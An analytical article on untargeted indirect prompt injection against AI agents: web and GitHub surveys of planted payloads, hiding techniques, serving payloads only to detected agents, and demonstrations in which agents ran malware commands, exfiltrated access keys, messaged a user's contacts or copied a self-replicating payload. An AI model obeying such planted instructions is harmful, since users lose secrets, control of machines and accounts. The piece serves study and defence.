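# Untargeted prompt injections against AI agents that share a model

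## Planted instructions, watering holes and shared models

An untargeted prompt injection is an instruction that someone plants in a web page, document or code repository in the hope that AI agents will read it and carry it out. The attacker doesn't choose a victim and may never learn who the victims were. An agent here is a language model joined to software that lets it read outside content and take actions, such as sending an email or running a command. The attack is a form of indirect prompt injection, so called because the instruction reaches the model through something it reads. The text of a planted instruction is called the payload. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) reports 15,387 payloads on 11,722 pages of live websites.

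Untargeted prompt injections deserve separate study because many agents run on the same language model. An attacker writes the payload once, and if it works on one agent, it may work on thousands of others that use the same model. It may also fail on most of them, because they share only the model.

### One stream of text

A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a sequence. When a company builds an assistant on such a model, the sequence contains the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), then the user's request, then any pages or files the assistant fetched to answer it. The model therefore receives the user's instructions and text from a stranger's web page in the same form.

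In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with a much older weakness in programs that query databases using the language SQL. In an SQL injection, the attacker types query code into a web form, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the database can never run the entry as a command. Language models have no comparable separation. In David C's words, "there is only ever 'next token'". His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in her CV telling the system to approve her, and the model may treat that line as one of its instructions, although she never had access to the system.

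Developers can label untrusted text and train a model to give it less authority. David C regards these measures as imposing a distinction between trusted and untrusted text that the underlying technology does not make, and he doubts that anyone will ever fix the vulnerability completely. He prefers to call the model a "confused deputy", the standard term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. He argues that a language model is "inherently confusable", unlike an ordinary confused deputy, which engineers can repair.

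Current models ignore the large majority of planted instructions in tests, but no mechanism in the models prevents them from following one. How often they do so varies with the model and the text.

The phrase "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone else plants instructions in content the model reads. They tried it on three kinds of system: their own chat application with mock tools, Microsoft's search assistant Bing Chat, and the code-completion tool GitHub Copilot. For Bing Chat, they wrote instructions into the comments of a web page's source code, which a browser does not display, and opened the page beside the assistant. The model followed them. At the time, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known trick for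 evading its rules, but it complied when similar text came from a page. The effect often lasted for the rest of the conversation. In one session, the planted text stated little more than a goal, to get the user's real name without arousing suspicion, and the model came up with the small talk itself.

These demonstrations used models that are now several generations old, and they show that the attack is possible but don't measure how often it succeeds. One result from the Copilot trials matters more today than it did then. An instruction in a code comment could steer the tool's suggestions in a small example, but its effect dropped sharply inside a larger application, where the model was the same but the text around the payload was different.

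### The model and everything else

Suppose an airline and a law firm each build an assistant on the same rented language model. The airline's assistant reads web pages and can book seats with a stored card. The law firm's assistant reads incoming documents, searches client files and sends email. Everything in an agent other than the model is its harness: the system prompt, the tools, the permissions, the code that turns a page into text for the model, and any filters. A deployment is one running combination of a model and a harness.

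A payload designed to obtain a client file can succeed only at the law firm, even if the model would comply in both deployments. A payload in a page's hidden comments reaches the airline's assistant only if the page-processing code keeps those comments; otherwise, the attack fails without the model having to refuse. So two deployments of one model can react differently to the same text even when the model is equally disposed to comply in both.

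Greshake and colleagues studied two applications that could share a model. Bing Chat ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 adapted for search. Their own application could also run on GPT-4, and had tools for reading and sending email, looking up an address book and storing notes. In a mock mailbox, they showed a planted message causing the assistant to email copies of the message to the user's contacts, as a computer worm does. The search components they describe in Bing Chat would not have let the assistant send email in response to the same message.

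Some definitions of "agent" are stricter. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires that the system keep a memory across turns and form plans toward a goal. Many simple tools would not meet that definition but would still be worth attacking, since an attacker needs only a model that reads strangers' text and can act.

### Waiting where the victims come

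The term "watering-hole attack" was in use in computer security long before language models. In such an attack, the attacker breaks into a website that the victims already visit and waits for them to arrive. The name comes from predators that wait for prey where it drinks. *Watering Hole*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, describes compromising legitimate sites with malware to infect their visitors.

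Attackers often have particular visitors in mind. MITRE's *Drive-by Compromise*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, describes the typical site as one that a specific community visits, such as a government, an industry or a region. Usually, a script on the page checks the visitor's browser version and, if that version has a known flaw, the page delivers code to exploit it. Some groups are more selective, such as APT37, which compromised South Korean sites and used a script to profile each visitor's browser before deciding what to deliver. APT37 also spread malware through file-sharing sites, where, MITRE notes, the group was less selective about who downloaded it.

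A recent campaign was closer to untargeted. In August 2025, Amazon disclosed that it had disrupted an operation by APT29, a group linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service (The Hacker News, 2025). According to AWS's *Amazon disrupts watering hole campaign by Russia's APT29*, the group broke into legitimate websites and redirected roughly 10% of their visitors, chosen at random, to fake security-check pages to get them to authorise an attacker's device on their Microsoft accounts. Amazon calls the campaign "opportunistic" and interprets it as an attempt to reach more people. The random selection kept the operation inconspicuous but did not single out people of interest to the group.

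A payload for AI agents can be aimed at any agent that reads it. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary*, a summary of research that the company presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, uses the term "watering hole" for instructions that an outsider posts in a software project and that developers' agents later read. A classical watering hole works because many visitors run the same browser with the same flaw, and here the shared language model takes the browser's place. The analogy is weaker when it comes to reliability. A working exploit for a browser version tends to work on the next machine with that version, whereas a language model's output usually involves chance and each harness surrounds the payload with different text. In NVIDIA's own trial, an agent that looked at screenshots followed a planted instruction, while the coding assistant Cursor, which read the underlying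 text, warned its user and refused. NVIDIA does not name the model inside Cursor, so the difference could lie in the model, the harness or both.

An attacker who emails an injection to one named person, by contrast, may know her employer and current projects, can guess what her assistant has access to, and can send a reworded message if the first fails. Exposure, the number of times agents read the payload, is perhaps one. A planted page may have an exposure in the thousands, but the attacker doesn't know what the user asked for, which tools the agent has or how its harness processes the page. The payload's yield is the attacker's total gain across all those readers.

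Greshake and colleagues distinguish passive delivery, in which the agent retrieves the payload itself, from active delivery, in which the attacker sends it, and they treat the choice of victim as a separate matter. Sending the same injected email to a million addresses is therefore an untargeted attack, even though the delivery is active. An attacker can also target victims through passive delivery, for example by planting the payload on a page that only a handful of journalists would ever search for.

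### A flan recipe in four steps

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn biography asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan in its message. He had not expected it to work, but NDTV reported that he later posted screenshots of a recruiter's message containing a job opportunity and a complete flan recipe.

The joke has the same four steps as a serious attack. First, Mattis planted the line in a place that he controlled and that recruiting software was likely to visit, though he did not know which software. Second, a recruiter's tool collected his profile and passed the biography to its model along with the rest. Third, the model treated a sentence in the profile as an instruction about how to write the message, although the recruiter had asked for nothing of the kind. The fourth step is an action that benefits whoever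 planted the line. The harness mattered here because, as the Daily Dot points out, the tool had access to an email system and could send what the model wrote. Mattis got a good story and some evidence that a machine had written to him. If the tool had also had access to the recruiter's files, an attacker could have planted a line in the same place to request them.

Each step can fail separately. A tool may never visit the profile, or may read only the job titles. The model may not follow the planted instruction, or may follow it in a draft that a human recruiter then corrects.

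The evidence for this case is weak. It rests on Mattis's own screenshots, what happened inside the tool can only be inferred from its output, and a recruiter could have pasted in a recipe by hand as a joke. Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* describes a similar case, in which a software developer's planted line led recruiting bots to write to him in mock Old English and address him as "My Lord". A bigger problem is that neither story shows how often the planted lines worked, because bots that read the biographies and wrote ordinary messages left nothing worth posting.

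### From one agent to the next

The danger of untargeted payloads depends almost entirely on how likely an agent is to obey a text that another agent on the same model has already obeyed. An average success rate doesn't settle this. Suppose a hundred payloads succeed in 10% of readings overall. If each payload works one time in ten, a success with the first agent reveals nothing new, and the chance with the second is still 10%. If instead ten of the payloads always work on this model and the other ninety never do, the attacker learns from a single success that the text is one of the ten and is certain to work on the next agent.

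The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the payload's instructions. Studies define an attempt differently enough to make two published figures incomparable. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan AI, in which 464 people attacked 13 models in simulated tasks. They produced 271,588 chats after duplicates were removed, each a single try at one model. After seeing the results, participants submitted 67,634 for judging, of which 8,648 passed. The success rate was therefore 3.2% per chat, which is the measure the study uses, or 12.8% per submission. In most scenarios, the study also required the agent to hide the harmful action from the user in its final reply, so a study without that condition would count more successes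 from the same behaviour.

A model can have several attack success rates, depending on what is counted. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the competition, succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 chats. When the researchers reran 2,679 attacks that had already succeeded against some model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. Participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). All three figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 35% would think the model was easy to break, and one who saw only the 0.5% might think the problem was solved.

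Repetition also changes the success rate. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI systems for the US government, advises evaluators to try each attack several times. Weights & Biases, which makes tools for machine-learning developers, reports that repeated attempts in the center's tests raised average success from 57% to 80%. With an untargeted payload, each agent that reads it is another attempt. The chance of at least one success over many readings is the relevant measure if the attacker needs just one victim, but if the attacker wants as many as possible, it is the success rate for a single reading, which repetition doesn't change.

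The competition also offers a first hint about whether an attack that has worked on one agent will work on the next. The researchers reran successful attacks on the models they had beaten, and many failed the second time. For the Claude and GPT models, at least half succeeded again. An arbitrary attempt on Claude Opus 4.5 would be expected to succeed only 0.5% of the time, so a text that has worked once is much more likely to work than an arbitrary one. It is less clear how far this carries over to strangers' agents. The participants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew the exact action they had to provoke. Each rerun also put the text back into the scenario it was written for, with the same harness and the same user request. Someone who plants a payload on a public page has none of these advantages.

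## Injections planted on the public web

A payload on a public page can work only if an agent opens the page and its harness passes the part containing the payload to the model. About half of the payloads researchers have found on live websites are in technical fields that browsers never display and that an agent's page reader may discard.

### How a payload reaches a model

An agent usually opens a page because its user named the site, a search engine returned the page, or a link led there. Search ranking therefore limits a payload's exposure. Almost no agent will open a page that ranks fortieth for every query, whichever model the agent runs on. Some AI systems answer from copies of pages saved earlier by a crawler, a program that visits and stores web pages. A single crawler visit can therefore expose many users' assistants to a payload.

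Few popular sites carry payloads, even though they offer the most readers. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, the survey that counted 15,387 payloads, found that injections are rarer among the 10,000 most popular domains in a public ranking and much more common beyond rank 100,000. Job boards, web hosts, shops and phone companies are exceptions, with elevated rates even near the top of the ranking. Job boards and marketplaces let outsiders publish on a busy site without breaking into it. In the survey's main source, 2,124 payloads (17.6%) were in material that outsiders had supplied this way, and another 220 were in comments, forum posts and similar content. The sites' own operators had published the rest.

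The text the model receives then depends on the page reader. Saxton (2026), in *Hidden prompts in web content*, describes a fake council page about bin collections in which he placed six instructions for AI assistants, five of them hidden from people. His page reader, a text extractor, left out the one in a code comment and the one in an image's description. It passed the other four to the model as ordinary page text because it ignored the styling that hid three of them. This was one person's informal test of his own system, and other page readers would have passed on a different set of instructions.

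*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ways agents read web pages. Some agents look at screenshots and see roughly what a person sees. Others read the page's underlying code, which can include hidden or off-screen text. A third group uses the accessibility tree, a list of labelled buttons, links and fields that browsers maintain mainly for software that reads pages aloud to blind users. An attacker who writes in plain view can reach all of these agents, but a human visitor may notice the text.

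Most of the injections are hidden from people who visit the pages. In the survey, 7,887 payloads (51%) were in HTTP headers, the fields that a server sends before a page to give details such as its file type. A harness that gives the model only the page's text discards these headers. Other payloads were in code comments, metadata or data blocks meant for search engines. About 70% of all payloads were in places that browsers never display, and styling concealed many of the rest, for example by making the text the same colour as its background. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, they found only 236 payloads that a person could see.

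### One page for people, another for agents

A website can also serve the payload to some visitors and not others. *A Whole New World* (Zychlinski, 2025) explains how this selective serving could work against agents. The server checks each visitor for signs of an agent, such as traces of automation software in the browser, a request from a data centre instead of a home, or identifying details that some companies, including OpenAI, publish about their agents. Visitors that are clearly agents receive a page with a payload, while people, known security crawlers and any visitor the server can't classify receive a harmless version.

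Web crawls miss injections that a server sends only to AI agents. A crawl records only what servers send to the crawler, and an attacker's server would send it a harmless page. An investigator who opened the page in an ordinary browser would also see nothing wrong.

Zychlinski tried the technique on an internal website with software documentation. The site served agents a version that required a secret key from the user's machine to view any content. The same payload worked on the coding assistant Cursor with each of three companies' models: Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts, and newer models have since replaced all three.

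Kang and her co-authors tested whether a website can recognise agents, to help site owners control scraping, the automated copying of their content. They recorded how six agents behaved on a site of their own, from how each opened a connection to how it moved the mouse. A simple classifier told the six apart from one another, from people and from ordinary crawlers without error. Three of the six ran on the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so the differences between those three must have come from their harnesses. An attacker could use such differences to send each harness a version of the payload that suits it, which would remove some of the guesswork of writing for unknown agents.

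The classifier's perfect score relied on data from a visitor's whole session. After only three requests, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was just above 60%. A server that has to choose a page at the first request would do worse, unless the agent announces itself. The test also covered only six agents, all following the same instructions.

Selective serving also has drawbacks for the attacker. The attacker must control the server, so someone who can only post a comment or a job advertisement cannot use the technique. The server also sends the harmless page to every agent it fails to recognise, so fewer agents see the injection. None of the surveys below measures how common selective serving is.

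### Eight pages in a million

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* drew mainly on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The survey searched about half of the October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website), for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. Articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so two reviewers checked the matches, partly in groups of near-identical cases. Of 27,860 matches, they confirmed 12,075, on 9,676 pages. The rest of the survey's payloads came from Censys and Shodan, two services that scan servers connected to the internet.

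Only the Common Crawl figures yield a rate, since the researchers queried the other two services specifically for injections. Dividing 9,676 by 1.2 billion gives about 8 pages per million. An agent that opened 100 randomly chosen pages a day would open an affected page roughly once every three and a half years. A million such agents would together open about 800 a day. But real agents don't choose pages at random, and the 9,676 pages are on just 285 hosts. Most agents would never open one, though an agent that read through an affected site could open dozens.

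Many of the payloads are near-copies. The researchers grouped them into 363 templates, with payloads in the same template differing only in details such as a number or a topic, and 54 templates cover 95% of all payloads. The most common template, an instruction to return random numbers, appears 3,504 times on 373 hosts. Some of this repetition comes from a single site owner who put the same line on every page. A demand for a story, for instance, is on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another template, an instruction to repeat a fixed phrase forever, is on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The survey found one header field on nearly the same number of hosts, which suggests that somebody copied one server configuration about a thousand times.

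Because these payloads repeat the same wordings, a defender could catch nearly all of them with a filter for a few dozen phrases. The filter would do little against an attacker who writes a new one.

Even without selective serving, the count is a lower bound, because the search could miss payloads written in languages other than English or phrased as ordinary advice, and it did not cover images. One of the survey's main results, that 99% of payloads try to replace the model's task outright, is also partly a product of the search method. Many of the search phrases were orders to disregard earlier instructions, which a careful attacker would avoid using.

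### Aimed mostly at scrapers

Only 13 of the 15,387 payloads sought data. Nine of these sought the agent's system prompt, and four sought secrets such as access keys. Another 157 contained commands, for example to delete files or databases. A larger group of 4,093 tried to protect personal information or copyrighted work from reuse, and 3,096 tried to expose bots, often by instructing any AI that filled in a form to include a telltale phrase. A further 1,521 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate. The counts overlap because one payload can have several labels.

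The largest group, with 8,894 payloads, is meant to disrupt the AI system that reads the page, usually by making it produce nonsense. The researchers class this group as offensive, but attack and defence are hard to tell apart here. One of their examples contains an instruction to return random numbers, followed by terms for anyone who trains an AI on the site's content. Crawlers and scrapers are the main targets, and site operators published more than three-quarters of all payloads. Much of the collection therefore reflects the dispute between website owners and AI companies over scraping. An agent doing an ordinary task can still read such a payload and return a useless summary, but whoever planted it gains little from that.

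### How long a payload stays

A payload's exposure grows the longer it stays in place. To find out how old the injections were, the researchers looked up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from about a year earlier, 65.8% already carried an injection then. The share was 77.3% for copies from six months earlier and 93.1% for those from three months earlier.

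These figures exclude payloads that site owners had removed by October 2025, so they overstate how long a newly planted payload is likely to last. When the researchers reloaded the pages in January 2026, 1,583 (34%) of the 4,608 payloads in ordinary page elements, such as paragraphs, had gone. The reasons included expired listings and changed forms. Some payloads may only have seemed to be gone because the site showed the researchers' automated browser a different page, though the researchers also rechecked pages by hand.

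An injection posted on someone else's job board will probably stay up for less time than one on a site the attacker owns. Header payloads may well last longest, since an operator sets them once for a whole server and visitors never see them.

### What models did with the pages

To test whether models obey these payloads, the researchers randomly selected 100 distinct ones, each with a page that contained it. They gave every page to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary, for a total of 5,200 trials. In 81 trials (1.6%), the model followed the payload instead of its task.

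| Models | Trials | Followed the payload | No usable output | Flagged the payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 195 (16.2%) | 57 (4.8%) |
| Medium (8 to 70 billion) | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 284 (14.2%) | 414 (20.7%) |
| Large (70 billion or more) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 144 (12.0%) | 166 (13.8%) |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 31 (3.9%) | 201 (25.1%) |

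The small models were clearly the weakest. Differences among the other classes rest on a handful of cases, and the closed class has only two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini. In six trials, the model warned about the injected instruction but still followed it.

The format of the page mattered at least as much as the model. When the researchers stripped pages to plain text, injections succeeded in 3.9% of trials, and in 8% of those with small models. The success rate was 1.1% for both the full page code and a structured snapshot of the displayed page, and 0.2% for the server's raw response, including its headers. According to the researchers, a model can tell from the code that text is hidden, whereas in plain text the hidden text looks like the rest of the page.

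Failed trials are unlikely to account for the whole gap. The longer formats may have overwhelmed some models, which produced nothing usable in 20.3% of trials with page code and 25.8% of trials with raw responses. But excluding the failed trials raises the success rate for page code only to about 1.4%. On this evidence, two deployments of the same model could differ severalfold in how often they follow injected instructions simply because one of them converts pages to text.

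The trials don't measure how often attackers can hijack agents. The models had no tools, so they couldn't send, buy or delete anything, and the researchers didn't test whether a payload that spoils a summary would also change an agent's next action. A deployed agent's harness could lower the success rate, while a longer task could raise it. The sample gave each distinct payload equal weight, however many pages carried it. Most of the collected payloads were blunt lines aimed at scrapers. A capable attacker would test a payload on the target model before planting it, so the 1.6% success rate for blunt lines is a poor guide to how well that payload would work.

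### Google's scan and Unit 42's cases

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search of Common Crawl for prompt injections. Its researchers looked for known injection phrases, used Gemini to classify the intent behind each match, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, notes meant to improve AI summaries, self-promotion and attempts to keep agents away. One site tried to lure agents to a page of text that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to obtain data. Several sites carried commands to delete the user's files, but Google thought these commands were unlikely to succeed. Most of the people responsible seemed to be individual website owners running experiments or playing pranks.

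Google also reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no count, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300, and it did not say whether it adjusted for differences in size between the monthly archives. Some coverage overstated the findings. AI News wrote that public web pages were "actively hijacking" companies' agents, but Google had found pages with planted instructions and reported no agent that had followed them.

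*Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has more examples with a criminal purpose. Unit 42 worked from the company's monitoring data. The main case, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, is a page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained instructions for AI systems that review advertisements to approve it, repeated and hidden in many different ways. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a deployed ad-review system.

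The report describes twelve more cases. Some payloads were instructions to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy running shoes, sign the user up for a paid plan, or recommend a site that impersonated a betting company. Others resembled the injections found in the Common Crawl searches, such as a demand to print "cabbage" five million times.

Unit 42's proportions differ sharply from those of the larger survey. Attempts to destroy data make up 14.2% of its detections, whereas only about 1% of the survey's payloads contained commands of any kind. The injections it detected were most often in visible text (37.8%). A security company's monitoring probably picks up more suspicious pages than a cross-section of the web would, and Unit 42 doesn't state how many pages its percentages are based on.

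Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such pages and recommends its products at the beginning and end of the report. This commercial interest may have influenced the severity labels. Unit 42 rates severity by what the planter wanted, so a hidden instruction on a small website for agents to delete their database counts as "critical" without evidence that any agent obeyed. Others can check the pages themselves, because Unit 42 lists their addresses. Its statement that it knows of no successful attack on an ad checker is also easy to believe, since reporting a success would have helped sell its products. Google has a reputation in security research to maintain, but it also builds AI agents and wants people to trust them.

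Later counts are hard to compare with these. According to IlSoftware.it's *Un sito può dare ordini nascosti agli agenti AI*, researchers at Signals Corps examined more than 217 million server responses from a 2026 edition of Common Crawl and found nearly 8,000 sites with headers addressed to AI systems. Only some of these headers were attempts to manipulate those systems. One of the more alarming headers urged agents to run a command, but it belonged to a research project that sets traps for agents, and the command started a legitimate security scanner.

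Injections are far more common where the writer expects a model to read the text and has something to gain. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* cites a May 2026 study of 196,682 résumés, about 1% of which contained hidden injections. That is more than a thousand times the share of affected pages in Common Crawl. The article also mentions 31 companies that, according to Microsoft, hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons to get themselves saved in the memory of people's assistants. An average over the whole web is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to an agent that screens job applicants or compares products.

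### Criminal tools and known victims

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for use against AI agents. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes sites where the security company Zscaler found hidden text meant to make agents pay in cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports Google's findings alongside similar ones from another security company, Forcepoint. The tools and planted pages are evidence of intent, but confirmed victims are much harder to find.

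Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* covers an August 2026 presentation in which the security company Zenity showed that a web page can take over a commercial agent. Zenity's researchers asked the agent in OpenAI's Atlas browser to sign up for a newsletter. Hidden instructions on the newsletter's page led the agent to message every contact in the user's WhatsApp account and invite them to sign up too. Zenity considered Atlas the best protected of the browser agents it tested. The researchers wrote the page knowing which product would read it, so the payload had the form of an untargeted injection but was meant for a known agent. OpenAI, which heard of the findings in January, says it has since strengthened its protections.

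TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* describes the closest thing to a real attack. Forever Security, another security company, found a file in a customer's downloads folder that looked like engineering notes but told coding agents to install malware and send out session tokens, the codes that keep a user logged in. The company suspects, but couldn't establish, that a compromised website put the file there. It says it stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and it later reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The case involves one machine, and the only evidence comes from Forever Security.

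None of these surveys and reports confirms that a planted web page has compromised large numbers of agents. Such an attack could go unnoticed for a time. Zychlinski points out that a payload can include an instruction to finish the user's task as well, so that the user has no reason to be suspicious. Selective serving would hide the page from anyone who went looking. But thousands of hijackings would leave thousands of unexplained payments, messages or logins, and somebody would probably have traced at least a few of them to the same page.

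## Injections planted in code repositories and packages

Programmers reuse one another's work, so a payload planted in one shared project can spread to many others. Most projects keep their code and documentation in a repository, a folder with a record of every change, on a site such as GitHub. Programmers often copy whole repositories to start their own projects. They also use packages, which are bundles of ready-made code that an installer downloads automatically.

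Each time someone reports a bug, GitHub fills in the form with a template written by the project's maintainers, including any notes that the finished page doesn't display. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched GitHub for hidden text addressed to AI agents. In 7,890 (60%) of the 13,141 items that their classifiers picked out, all the hidden text came from such templates.

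A coding agent also has better reason than a browsing agent to act on instructions it finds. An instruction to run a command is out of place on a news site, but a project's README, the document that introduces it to newcomers, often includes such instructions, and a user who asks an agent to set up the project wants it to follow them. Many agents can run these commands on the user's machine, with access to the user's files and passwords. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, a 2026 paper on how developers review instructions for agents, cites an estimate that 22–29% of about 128,000 projects had adopted coding agents.

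### Who writes the text and whose agent reads it

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in a public project. Many projects run agents that sort new issues, look for duplicates or review changes. Most of these agents receive the raw text, including HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. A maintainer may see an ordinary bug report while the project's agent also reads a hidden paragraph.

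A project's maintainers write its README, and visitors' agents read it. A payload there can reach everyone who tries the project, but the attacker must control the project or get a change accepted. The security company HiddenLayer hid a payload in a README and had a user ask Cursor to copy the project and help set it up. Cursor searched the user's files for access keys and sent the keys out without asking permission. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026) describes a benchmark that uses 500 real READMEs, with payloads in the setup or requirements sections, where users are unlikely to question a command.

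Many repositories also contain instruction files, in which developers give agents standing guidance on how to work on the project. One study cited in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* found such files in 90.6% of repositories configured for agent tools. Everything in these files is meant as an instruction, so an attacker who alters one of the files doesn't have to disguise a payload as something else.

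Dependencies and extensions contain code as well as text. A dependency is a package that a project needs in order to work, and installing it may run some of its code immediately. An extension adds functions to an agent or to a programmer's editor. Its text can also carry a payload, and Chu points out that a malicious tool can have hidden instructions in the description that agents read. But an attacker whose code already runs on the victim's machine doesn't need a model to follow injected instructions. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant that could cause commands in a project's configuration files to run automatically once the user had agreed to trust the project.

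### A planted issue and a planted package

For its watering-hole demonstration at Black Hat, NVIDIA invented a Python library called PyCronos and attacked it from a separate GitHub account, as an outsider would. The researchers opened an issue in which they claimed that the library's Windows integration was broken and gave a command to reproduce the error. PyCronos had no Windows integration, which a human maintainer would probably have noticed. The command downloaded and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

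When a user asked the demonstration version of Anthropic's computer-use agent for help with the project's open issues, the agent read the issue and ran the command. Anthropic had released that version with a warning about prompt injection and advice to run it only in isolation. Cursor refused to run the same command, so the researchers moved the download into the installer of a harmless-looking package and opened a pull request that added the package to the project's dependencies. When asked to review open pull requests, Cursor installed the listed packages to test the change, which gave the attacker control of the user's machine.

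Cursor had recognised a suspicious command in an issue, but it didn't notice the same threat inside a package. The second attack didn't need a planted command, because Cursor installed the dependencies as part of reviewing a change. Cursor's harness made this attack easier, since its system prompt encouraged the model to read issues and pull requests. The attack also assumed that the user had allowed Cursor to run commands automatically. NVIDIA doesn't report how many attempts it made, so the demonstration provides no success rate, unlike the Gray Swan competition, which also tested coding agents.

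Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, measured how the user's request affects the success rate of attacks that plant malicious code in a repository. They poisoned 20 real repositories and ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, using GPT-5.4, 1,920 times. They counted an attack as successful if the run sent a planted secret to a server they controlled. Attacks succeeded in 45.5% of runs when the user asked the agent to run the project's tests, 24.9% when the user asked it to install the project, 14.8% when asked to add a feature, and 8.6% when asked to fix a bug.

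An agent asked to run all the tests is likely to execute a poisoned test file, but one asked to fix a bug may never run it. Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn users more often but did not clearly reduce the attack's success rate, often because the warning came after the code had run. The success rate measures how often an agent runs malicious code, not how often it obeys a written instruction. But an attacker who plants a written instruction also doesn't know what the user will ask the agent to do.

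### A licence that copies itself

Yeung (2025), in *Prompts Gone Viral*, describes HiddenLayer's CopyPasta attack, a self-replicating prompt injection. Yeung hid the payload in a README comment, disguised as a software licence that agents had to copy into every file they created or edited. When a user asked Cursor to create a project from a template containing this README, it wrote a new README with the full payload in a hidden comment. It also inserted a line of code that contacted HiddenLayer's website. Yeung thinks the disguise works partly because coding assistants treat licences as important.

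A payload that copies itself could gain much more exposure, since each copy is another place where an agent may read it. Deleting the original doesn't remove the copies. The worm that Greshake and colleagues demonstrated in a mock mailbox also copied itself. Yeung argues that such attacks are more dangerous in code than in email, because code written by an agent is likely to be run, while people usually check an email before an assistant sends it, and email assistants can do little beyond leaking data.

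Three other coding assistants, Windsurf, Kiro and Aider, also copied the payload into new files. Yeung doesn't give the number of attempts or name the models, so it is unclear whether these products behaved alike because they shared a model. The inserted code was harmless, and the demonstration did not test whether the payload could spread through a chain of projects belonging to different people. Yeung acknowledges that the attack is fairly easy to spot because it changes many files at once and some assistants show the user the copied comment.

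### Real attacks on GitHub

The best evidence for 2026 comes from Nakibly and Babo of the security company Radware, who examined about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. Two-thirds came from a complete set of the public issues and pull requests created from June to September 2026, and the rest came from an incomplete archive going back to August 2025. The researchers looked for text that GitHub hides from readers, rather than for typical phrases. Language models then classified this text, and people reviewed the 5,251 items left after template text was removed.

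The researchers confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text for AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million of the items examined. In most of the others, projects were coordinating their own agents, adjusting an AI reviewer's style or setting rules for contributors' agents. The classifiers had labelled 1,019 of the manually reviewed items as attacks, but only 32 of those were. The count of 43 excludes attacks written in plain view, so the true number is higher.

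The researchers also searched the READMEs of the two million most popular repositories. They found attacks in four, two of which were renamed copies of the others. One payload, added by the project's lead developer, was an encoded instruction to buy digital tokens. The other told coding agents to carry out a long download and training process without asking the user. A further search of 250,000 new repositories found no attacks. An attacker can reach many potential victims through a README, but planting a payload in one usually requires a maintainer willing to attack the project's own users.

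Most of the 43 attacks in issues and pull requests were targeted. Twenty-four addressed a particular agent that the project ran, such as the one that labels new issues. Nine of the attacks named the agent's tools or output fields, so whoever wrote them had evidently studied the project's setup. In July 2026, for example, someone posted a bug report to the repository of Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. The report contained a hidden instruction for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token to a place where a later step could reveal it.

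The other 19 attacks addressed any agent that read the text. Eleven came from a single account, which posted the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on one day in June. Before starting work on the issue, an agent was supposed to follow the account, mark all its repositories as favourites and copy the repository. This would make the account look more popular, and the attacker didn't need to know anything about the agent's owner. Only three of the 19 attacks sought secrets. Some were more targeted than their wording suggests. For example, the owner of a small game bot has a coding agent implement users' requests, and one user submitted a feature request with a hidden instruction to award that user a million points.

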